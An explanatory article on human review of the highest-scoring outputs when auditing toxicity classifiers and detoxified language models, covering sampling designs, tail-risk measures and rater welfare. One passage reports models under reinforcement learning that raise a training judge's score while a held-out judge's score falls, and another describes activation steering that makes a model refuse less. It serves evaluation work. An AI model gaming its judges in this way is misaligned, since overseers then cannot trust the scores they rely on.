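# Human review of the highest-risk outputs when auditing harm classifiers and detoxified models

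## What do harm classifiers score, and why do people check the highest scores?

A harm classifier is a model that scores text for toxicity or another harm. It may be a small network trained on labelled comments or, increasingly, a large language model prompted to score the text. Developers of language models use these scores to filter training data, to reward or penalise a model during training, to block harmful outputs, and to compare finished models.

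In a human review of the highest-risk outputs, auditors collect a model's outputs, pick out those most likely to be harmful (usually the ones with the highest classifier scores) and ask people to rate them. Auditors use the ratings to check whether the language model still produces harmful text and whether the classifier scored the text correctly. Much of the early evidence comes from detoxified models, which are language models that developers have changed or filtered to produce fewer outputs that a classifier scores as toxic.

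### What a toxicity score means

For most of the past decade, the usual classifier in this research was Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Publishers used it to moderate online comments. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

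Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Most work on detoxified models adopted this definition. It is narrow because it concerns a remark's effect on a conversation, so it does not cover polite instructions for building a weapon, or a stereotype that shows up only across thousands of outputs. The labels behind the scores were looser than the definition, since according to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if they did not expect it to make anyone leave.

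The score runs from 0 to 1. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that it measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text at 0.7 is not necessarily more severe than one at 0.5. A crude one-word insult might score 0.95 because almost any reader would object to it, while a veiled threat might score only 0.5 because its wording is ambiguous, even though the threat is worse. Jigsaw offers a separate score for severe toxicity, but later research mostly used only the general one.

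Researchers disagree about what the probability refers to. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, a 2025 study of social media posts, interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, unlike any real collection of text. On a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 2 texts in 100 are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 16%. This calculation assumes that the score is accurate on the balanced set, and that the toxic texts in both sets are otherwise alike, as are the harmless ones. A high score is therefore good evidence of toxicity, but its strength depends on how common toxicity is in the text being scored.

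### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave researchers a common set of inputs for comparing language models. The team scored sentences from a large corpus of English web text with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each of four equal score bands. They cut each sentence in half and used the first halves as 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of them toxic by Perspective API's score. A model under test continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective API scores every continuation.

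Two metrics summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, if the highest scores for three prompts are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.60. The probability of toxicity is 2/3, because two of the three maxima reach 0.5. The other 72 continuations don't affect either figure.

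On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.47. The second number is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations passes the toxicity threshold, so it doesn't mean that about half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. If every continuation had the same chance p of passing, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, which is 0.47 when p is only 2.5%. Real prompts differ, so the true average rate is probably somewhat higher, but the metric magnifies rare events by design. It also magnifies rare classifier errors, since a harmless continuation has 25 chances per prompt to score high by mistake.

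Researchers knew about such mistakes from the start. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written web documents, they agreed with the classifier on 88%. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and the classifier's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small and the judges were three of the paper's authors, but one would expect a drop when a classifier trained on people's comments is applied to machine text. The scores also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the same prompts with a later version of Perspective API, in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way.

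### Three ways to detoxify a model

The first method filters the training data. Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, scored the documents in C4, a large corpus of web text, removed those with high scores, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of them, while lowering the threshold to 0.05 left only 22%.

Output filtering discards some of a model's outputs without changing the model. In the DeepMind version, the system generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the lowest-scoring of the four.

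Steering changes a model's output during generation. In Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a small classifier takes the language model's internal activations as input, and the method shifts those activations towards text that the classifier predicts to be non-toxic, while keeping the language model's next-word predictions close to the original ones. PPLM was slow. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, still compared GPT-2 with a steering method called DExperts on RealToxicityPrompts and scored both with Perspective API.

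The methods worked very well by automatic metrics, especially together. Welbl and colleagues combined the strictest data filter with the output filter, which reduced the probability of toxicity from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts. Human raters also found the detoxified models less toxic on average, but they disagreed with many of the remaining high toxicity scores.

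### Why the score used in training cannot serve as the audit

In all three methods, a classifier decides what counts as toxic, and the method selects for text with low scores. The score can fall because the outputs have become less harmful or because they have shifted towards harmful text that the classifier fails to recognise, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened. For example, if a classifier misses veiled threats, a filter built on it lets them through, and an evaluation with the same classifier misses them too. Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in the history of Perspective API, which researchers used to filter training corpora, label data and grade the resulting models.

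A partial remedy is to use a held-out scorer, a classifier that was not used to train or filter the model under evaluation. Recent work on reinforcement learning, where a model trains directly for a high score from a judge, shows most clearly what a held-out scorer can reveal. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using one language model as the training judge and holding out a stronger one. Both judges' scores rose at first, but around step 240 the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Strictness alone cannot explain this divergence, because a stricter judge's scores would have been lower by a constant amount throughout training. The judges scored answer quality rather than toxicity, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

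Classifiers that weren't used in training can also confirm a result. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of training a model to be less toxic and scored the final models with four classifiers, one of which had supplied the reward. The best methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning under all four, but the size of the benefit depended on the classifier, ranging from about fourfold to about tenfold for one method.

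The value of such a check depends on how independent the second scorer is. Two of the four classifiers in *Dr. Post-Training* were trained on the same Jigsaw comments, so they may well make the same mistakes. In the DeepMind study, the evaluator was only partly independent. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective API could remain the evaluator, but they filtered the training data with Perspective API itself. Even a stronger judge model's ratings are not human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's rating from its own training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 training steps while its rating from a reference judge fell from 803 to 502, but the paper explicitly does not claim that people would see a decline in quality.

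Human raters can directly judge what the scores are meant to predict, which a second classifier cannot do. If toxicity is language that drives people out of a discussion, then people's reactions are the standard and the classifier estimates them. Human ratings are expensive, raters disagree with each other, and reading toxic text for hours is unpleasant. These problems limit how many outputs an audit can cover, which is one reason to have raters focus on the highest-scoring ones.

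### Averages and tails

The other reason to check the highest scores is that the harm is concentrated there. Most outputs of a modern language model are harmless, so an average over all of them reveals little about the few that are not. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average and leave the rare severe failures untouched. The tail is the small share of outputs with the greatest harm, and tail risk is the risk from those outputs.

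A common measure of it, borrowed from finance, is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average harm over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Write H for the harm of an output and q_p(H) for the level of harm that a share p of outputs does not exceed. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(H)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_p(H)\,dp$$

For a finite sample this amounts to sorting the outputs by harm and averaging the worst ones. Suppose ten outputs have harm ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.15. With α = 0.2 the worst fifth is the last two outputs, and the CVaR is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. A second model whose ten outputs all rate 0.15 has the same mean and a CVaR of only 0.15. A single percentile is a poorer guide than CVaR, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain, because it ignores whatever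 lies beyond it. Here the 90th percentile is 0.5, and it would stay at 0.5 if the worst output rated 0.6 or 1.0. (Papers that train models for high reward apply CVaR to the lowest rewards instead, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.)

The formula doesn't specify whether a person or a classifier rates the harm. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models to do better on their worst cases and measured toxicity with the classifier toxic-bert, so the improvement they report is in the tail by classifier score. Chen and colleagues treat the human rating as the true harm and the classifier's score as a stand-in for it. The outputs a classifier scores highest can differ from those people rate as most harmful. For example, the classifier may give a high score to a harmless sentence that mentions a minority group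 and miss a veiled threat that people would rate as very harmful.

### Counting a classifier's errors

To compare scores with human judgement, auditors usually pick a threshold and call every output above it flagged. Suppose that people rated all of 1,000 outputs, with these results:

| | Raters: harmful | Raters: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
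| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that raters call harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that raters also call harmful, here 15 in 50, or 30%. The 35 flagged outputs that raters called harmless are false positives, and the 5 harmful outputs that the classifier did not flag are false negatives. Precision can be low even when the classifier makes few mistakes overall. This classifier wrongly flagged under 4% of the harmless outputs, but harmless outputs outnumbered harmful ones 49 to 1.

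Even at 30% precision, the flags save a lot of reading. The fifty flagged outputs contain fifteen harmful texts, whereas fifty chosen at random would contain one on average. But an auditor who reads only the flagged outputs can measure the precision without learning that there are five harmful outputs among the other 950.

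## How are outputs chosen for human rating?

To count the harmful outputs a classifier missed, auditors have to rate some that it did not flag. The simplest way is to rate a random sample of everything the model wrote, but when harm is rare, raters spend nearly all their time on harmless text. Suppose that 0.3% of a model's outputs score 0.75 or more. A random sample of 300 contains about one of these on average, and there is a 41% chance that it contains none. To get 45 of them, enough to roughly compare high scores with human judgement, auditors would need a random sample of about 15,000.

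Social networks faced this problem earlier. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describes a large network that sends samples of posts to human labellers to estimate how much rule-breaking content its automatic filters miss. For some policies, this content makes up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 posts. Even though the network picks the samples carefully, the labellers find no violations on many days, so the network reports an upper limit instead of an estimate.

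Harmful outputs from language models can be just as rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. The researchers used an automatic judge to label the answers, since three million per model were too many for people to read.

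### The sampling design of the DeepMind study

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into score bands and draws a set number from each for human rating. Welbl and colleagues used it to compare detoxified models, most of whose outputs had low scores. For each model they proceeded as follows:

1. They generated 100 continuations per prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, each up to 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and cut each continuation at its last complete sentence.
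2. They scored each prompt together with its continuation using Perspective API and sorted the results into four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more.
3. They chose 300 texts, taking 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% from the four bands. That makes 105, 105, 45 and 45 texts. A quarter of the 300 had toxic prompts.
4. They shuffled the texts from different models together. At least three people, from a pool of 49, rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure.
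5. They dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1%), counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the ratings of each text. Finally they weighted the ratings to compensate for the extra high-scoring texts.

The bands depend on the prompt and continuation together, while the raters judged only what the continuation added. A harmless continuation of a vile prompt can therefore land in the top band. This does not bias the estimate of the overall rate, because any division into bands works as long as the auditors know each band's size. But the share of toxic ratings in the top band is not the classifier's precision on continuations. To measure that precision, Welbl and colleagues used the score of the continuation alone.

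The team could draw 45 texts from a band only if the model had produced that many. High scores were so scarce for the most strictly filtered model that the team had to raise the number of prompts to 35,000. When it combined all three detoxification methods, only 3 texts remained in the top band. Even if raters had called all 3 harmless, the true rate of toxic texts in that band could still have been as high as 63%. Such a small band barely affects the overall rate, but a comparison between high scores and human judgement depends on it entirely.

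### From ratings to an overall rate

The raw share of texts that raters call harmful is meaningless as a description of the model, because the auditors chose how many high-scoring texts to include. To recover the overall rate, they multiply the rate in each band by the band's share of all outputs and add up the results:

$$\hat{r}=\sum_{b} W_b\,\frac{x_b}{n_b}$$

Here W_b is the share of all outputs that fall in band b, n_b is the number of texts rated from it, and x_b is the number that raters called harmful. The shares W_b cost almost nothing to find, since the classifier can score every output. An invented example with the numbers of texts from the DeepMind design:

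| Score band | Share of all outputs | Texts rated | Called toxic | Rate in band | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 97% | 105 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2% | 105 | 5 | 4.8% | 0.095% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.7% | 45 | 9 | 20% | 0.14% |
| 0.75 or more | 0.3% | 45 | 18 | 40% | 0.12% |
| All | 100% | 300 | 32 | | 0.36% |

The weighted estimate is 0.36%. Without weights it would be 32/300, or 10.7%, which is thirty times too high.

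The weights also make some ratings count far more than others. One toxic text among the 105 from the lowest band would have raised the estimate from 0.36% to 1.28%, while one more in the top band would have added less than 0.01 percentage points. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that operate software tools, has the same problem. One of its authors labelled 83 Portuguese responses, drawn in unequal numbers from the four categories that an automatic judge had assigned. When these labels are weighted to represent all 16,822 responses in which a model made a substantive tool call, an estimated 82.5% were harmful, compared with 94.8% according to the judge. The interval around the human figure is wide, from 69.4% to 92.9%, because a rare disagreement between the human and the judge can represent hundreds of responses.

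### What zero finds leave open

In the example, raters found nothing toxic in the lowest band, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen texts are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

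With 105 harmless texts, the upper limit is 3/105, or about 2.9%. Since the band holds 97% of all outputs, it could add 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate, raising it from 0.36% to 3.1%. The other three bands together have a standard error of only about 0.06 points. The textbook formula for the standard error leaves out this band's uncertainty because it assumes there is none when no harmful texts were found. It would give a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.48%, which is much too narrow.

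An ordinary random sample of 300 would have given a tighter upper limit on the overall rate. It would contain about 291 texts from the lowest band and probably one toxic text in total, which would imply an upper limit of about 1.6%. The stratified design gives more information about the high-scoring bands but less about the lowest band, which contains nearly all the texts.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through this for Pinterest, where a language model does most of the labelling, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If a labeller catches a share r of the harmful items and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones, then a true rate θ produces a measured rate of

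$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

When the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Auditors who know r and f can solve the equation for θ. In the invented example, if raters wrongly labeled one in 200 harmless texts as toxic, mistakes in the lowest band would add 0.49 points on average, more than the whole estimate. Collecting several ratings per text helps, as long as the raters don't share the same misunderstanding.

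### What flagged outputs alone can estimate

Suppose the auditors in the example flag every output that scores 0.5 or more and have people rate only those. The two upper bands hold 1% of all outputs, and the toxic texts in them make up 0.14% + 0.12% = 0.26% of all outputs, so precision is 26%. Counting 27 toxic texts among 90 would give 30%, because the top band is overrepresented even among the flagged texts. If the auditors also know that the classifier flags 1% of outputs, they can conclude that, apart from sampling error, at least 0.26% of all outputs are toxic.

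Ratings of flagged outputs alone cannot be used to estimate the overall rate or the classifier's recall, which is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Using the ratings from all four bands, the best estimate of recall is 0.26/0.355, or 73%. If the rate in the lowest band were at its upper limit, recall would be only 8%, but the ratings of flagged outputs would be the same. Studies that attack a model have the same limitation if people check only the outputs that an automatic judge marks as harmful.

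*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect grievances in text, uses different samples to answer different questions. It uses sentences that score high on a word list to measure the list's precision, and sentences that score close to zero to measure how much the list misses. It estimates how common grievances are only from a uniform random sample, or from a stratified sample reweighted to a stated population.

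### How to divide a fixed rating budget

Neyman (1934) worked out the division that makes a stratified estimate of the overall rate most precise. The number of items drawn from a band should be proportional to the band's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it:

$$n_b = n\,\frac{W_b S_b}{\sum_j W_j S_j}$$

where n is the total budget and S_b is the standard deviation of the ratings in band b. For a yes-or-no rating with harmful rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half of the texts are harmful and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none are. Large bands and mixed bands therefore need more ratings.

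The formula requires the rates that the audit is meant to find, so auditors have to guess them or run a pilot. With the rates from the example and an assumed rate of 0.1% for the lowest band, the formula assigns 235 of the 300 ratings to the lowest band and 33, 21 and 11 to the others. The lowest band gets more than twice as many ratings as in the DeepMind design. If the auditors instead assumed a rate of zero for the lowest band because they had found no harm there, S would be zero, the formula would assign that band no ratings, and the audit would miss any harm in it.

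Neyman was aware of this danger. Drawing on his work on a survey of Polish workers, he compared districts where workers made up 60% of the population with districts where they made up 5%. He pointed out that the second group shouldn't be left out, because it could contain as many workers in total as the first, with quite different family conditions. He also warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than sampling each group in proportion to its size, which he advised when researchers don't know the variation in advance. An audit's lowest score band resembles the 5% districts, since its rate of harm is tiny but it may hold much of the total harm, and of a kind the classifier doesn't recognise.

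*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning. It replayed evaluations that already had every human label, to check how close each sampling method came to the full result. The data were human preferences between pairs of answers, and human checks of whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by the evidence they cited. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without score bands than with ten bands sampled in proportion to size. Using the scores again to correct the final estimate reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible linear correction.

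When Liu, Zou and colleagues divided the labels unequally, based on the variation that the automatic scores predicted, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 50%, and rose for the other 6, by as much as 72%. In the worst case, one system's highest-scoring answers had scores so close to 1 that the formula predicted almost no variation among them and cut their share from 25 labels to 5, but people had rejected 23% of those answers. A toxicity audit could easily repeat this mistake, because a classifier can give equally high scores to harmless sentences that contain a slur or an identity term.

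The paper recommends starting with proportional sampling within score bands. This advice doesn't transfer directly to rare harms, because a proportional sample of 300 texts in the invented example would have 291 in the lowest band and only one in the highest. Auditors who also want to measure the precision of high scores have to set a minimum sample size for the top bands and accept a less precise estimate of the overall rate. Using more bands can also increase the error. When 100 labels were divided among four task groups with ten bands each, 30 of the 40 cells had only two labels, and five bands per group gave a smaller error.

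#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection, rather than setting one quota per band, and weights each rating by the inverse of that chance. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select posts with a probability proportional to the number of views times a risk score, plus a small constant so that posts with very low scores can still be selected. Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

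Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score, and weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring items that still entered the sample had very large weights. The team monitors this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 300 ratings in the invented example, it is about 112.

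Importance sampling can also change which texts a model generates in the first place, which helps when there is almost nothing in the top band to rate. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample k answers x from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

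$$\hat{r}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the unsafe model, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of an answer. For the estimate to be correct, the unsafe version must be able to produce everything that the original can. For it to be precise, the two models must not differ too much, so the team mixes some of the original model back in, or switches to it after the first few tokens.

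The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000. People could read 500 answers to one request, but could hardly read that many for each of the 313 requests. In the study, an automatic judge classified answers as harmful, so the results concern the tail under that judge's definition of harm. The method requires access to the model's weights and estimates the risk for only one exact wording of a request. Harmless-looking paraphrases changed that risk by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for one request and 19% for a paraphrase of it.

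Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without building an unsafe version of it. They periodically shift sampling effort towards half-finished answers whose internal representations suggest they will end in the rare event.

#### Active testing

Auditors can also use the ratings they already have to decide what to rate next. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for test sets in general, mostly with image classifiers, and showed how to remove the bias from picking test items selectively. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) extends it with a second model that predicts the results for unlabelled items. Researchers can retrain this model as labels come in. The approach assumes that labels cost much more than computing, which is true of human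 ratings of harm.

Its advantage over plain stratified sampling is doubtful so far. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted a recent active method to their 19 question-answering systems. It did better than random selection with the same pilot labels for 18 of the systems, but better than proportional sampling within score bands for only 4. Using pilot labels cautiously to set the quotas for each band gave better estimates for 17 of the 19 systems than setting quotas from the scores alone, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A small pilot is even less informative for rare harms, since the pilot sample will contain no harmful outputs from most bands.

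### Rater welfare as a limit on the design

Reading abusive text is harder on people than reading harmless text, and a purely statistical plan doesn't account for this. Welbl and colleagues therefore allowed no more than 30% of the texts that people rated to have a Perspective API score above 0.5. The two upper bands, at 15% each, added up to exactly this limit.

The limit adds work when auditors want to study high-scoring texts closely. To get ratings for 200 texts that score above 0.5, they must also get ratings for about 467 that score lower. The limit doesn't hinder estimates of the overall rate, because the formula for the best allocation already puts most ratings in the lowest band. Because the limit applies to the classifier's scores rather than to what raters find upsetting, it cannot protect them from harmful texts with low scores.

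DeepMind's research ethics committee reviewed the study before it began. The raters were contractors paid hourly by Google's internal labelling service, so they had no financial reason to rush. Their training took about an hour and included a section on well-being. They could decide how long to work on the toxic texts, alternate with other tasks, or opt out, which some did.

The team asked raters whether the task affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. Raters answered after their first 100 ratings, or at the start of a later session, and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Based on each rater's most negative answer, 30.2% chose "much more", 32.1% chose "a bit more", 26.4% said it was about the same, and 11.3% said less. Using the most negative answer makes the effect look larger than an average would. But people who opted out early had few chances to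 answer, and they may have been among the most affected. The survey measured only how raters felt during the work, not whether the effects lasted.

Better evidence on lasting harm comes from content moderation. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) summarizes studies of commercial moderators, especially those who review child sexual abuse material. Some moderators had symptoms similar to post-traumatic stress disorder at levels comparable to emergency responders, along with intrusive thoughts, cynicism and emotional numbness. Toxicity raters mostly see milder material, so these findings indicate the harm that can occur in extreme cases rather than the effects of a typical audit.

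There is less research on people who test language models. Much of it concerns red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful outputs and then document them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on the psychological effects, though it cites one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. The 2026 review still describes research on red-teamers' mental health as limited. It adds that red-teamers may have the harder task, because they have to act out harmful behaviour as well as read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) uses legal precedents and the history of workplace safety to argue that employers have an ethical duty to protect red-teamers from lasting harm.

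Working conditions outside research studies are often worse than DeepMind's. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists a lack of mental health protections among their complaints. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the volume.

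Letting a language model do most of the rating can reduce human raters' exposure to harmful content. Dobi and colleagues give this as a benefit of their system at Pinterest, where trained professionals now check only selected items. Because the model's errors affect the measured rates, Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same selection probabilities, and uses their labels to estimate how often the model is wrong.

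## What did raters find in the top-scored outputs of detoxified models?

Welbl and colleagues had people rate outputs from a standard 1.4-billion-parameter language model and seven detoxified versions of it. On average, the raters found the detoxified versions less toxic than the standard model. Some outputs still scored above 0.75 on Perspective API after strong detoxification, but the raters called most of these harmless.

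### Average toxicity fell by both measures

All three detoxification methods lowered the probability of toxicity, the chance of at least one high score in 25 continuations:

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering with PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
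| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The team reports sixfold and 17-fold reductions from the best earlier result, GPT-2 with PPLM, which scored 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones. The 17-fold figure is rough because the divisor, 0.01, is rounded. With scores this low, the team doubted further gains on the metric would mean anything and turned to human raters.

Average human ratings fell too, and the versions with lower average Perspective API scores mostly had lower average human ratings. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues at NVIDIA adapted DeepMind's rating instructions and also report a strong correlation between Perspective API scores and human ratings. They studied models of up to 530 billion parameters. Before detoxification, every model from 126 million parameters upwards had a probability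 of toxicity between 57% and 59%, since all had learned from the same text. The small size of DeepMind's model therefore probably didn't make its average toxicity unusual.

Agreement on averages says little about the highest scores, which are too rare in a strongly detoxified model to affect its average much.

### Continuations that scored above 0.75

Welbl and colleagues compared the average score with the average human rating for human-rated continuations that scored above 0.75. The two matched well for the standard model. As detoxification got stronger, the average score of these continuations stayed at about 0.85, but their average human rating fell to nearly zero, according to DeepMind's summary of the study.

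The paper prints some high-scoring texts from a model with filtered training data and an output filter, including a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90), a paragraph about salmon production (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). A review of a music app called Idiot B+ scored 0.81, presumably because of the name, but the salmon paragraph contains no obvious insult or swear word. The authors chose these examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

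Truncated words can't explain the high scores, because the texts that people rated all ended at a complete sentence. RealToxicityPrompts normally cuts off continuations after 20 tokens, which can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end and cause a high score.

The small number of texts behind these averages is a weakness. The version with all three methods had only three texts in the top band. The score used for sampling included the prompt, so the design did not guarantee any particular number of continuations above 0.75. Human ratings fell across several versions as detoxification got stronger, which is better evidence than the individual averages.

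Some of the standard model's high-scoring outputs were false positives too. In one continuation that scored 0.75, a student complains about having to attend a lecture and adds "Damn, that's just rude". But the model also produced many real insults, so its high scores were usually correct.

If most of the remaining high scores are mistakes, lowering them further may not make the model less toxic, but it can still make the model worse. Filtering the training data at 0.05 reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filtered model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Raters noticed little of this damage and found the texts almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before.

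### How closely did scores follow human ratings?

Welbl and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same texts. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They did this for Perspective API and for the BERT classifier that they had used in the output filter:

| Version of the model | Perspective API and raters | BERT and raters |
|---|---|---|
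| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Steering with PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Filtered at 0.05, with output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of filtering weakened the correlation for Perspective API, and together they reduced it to 0.17. Steering with PPLM raised it to 0.59 when used alone and to 0.49 when added to the two filters. So not every kind of detoxification makes the scores less informative. However, the 0.49 provides almost no evidence about high scores, because the version with all three methods produced so few of them.

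After output filtering with BERT, the classifier's correlation with the raters was 0.62, slightly higher than for the standard model. This is surprising, because one would expect a classifier to become less informative about outputs it has already filtered. Perspective API's correlation fell, and BERT did better than Perspective API for seven of the eight versions. The sampling may explain part of this, since the team deliberately picked texts with high Perspective API scores and so collected many of that classifier's false positives.

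For toxic prompts, the standard model's correlation was low for continuations of fewer than 50 words and higher for longer ones. Most earlier work had scored continuations of only 20 tokens.

#### Correlations within the top band

The paper gives correlations for each score band. In the top band, the correlation for toxic prompts fell from 0.65 for the standard model to 0.13 for the model trained on data filtered at 0.05. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems that high scores stopped being informative.

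These correlations are based on few texts. Each model had 45 texts in the top sampling band, and a quarter of all rated texts had toxic prompts. If the toxic prompts were spread evenly over the bands, each correlation comes from about 11 texts. The approximate 95% intervals are then 0.08 to 0.90 for the standard model and −0.51 to 0.68 for the filtered one, so the drop in correlation could be due to chance. The number of texts may be higher, because the prompt counted towards the score and toxic prompts may therefore have been more common in the top band. With 30 texts per model, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

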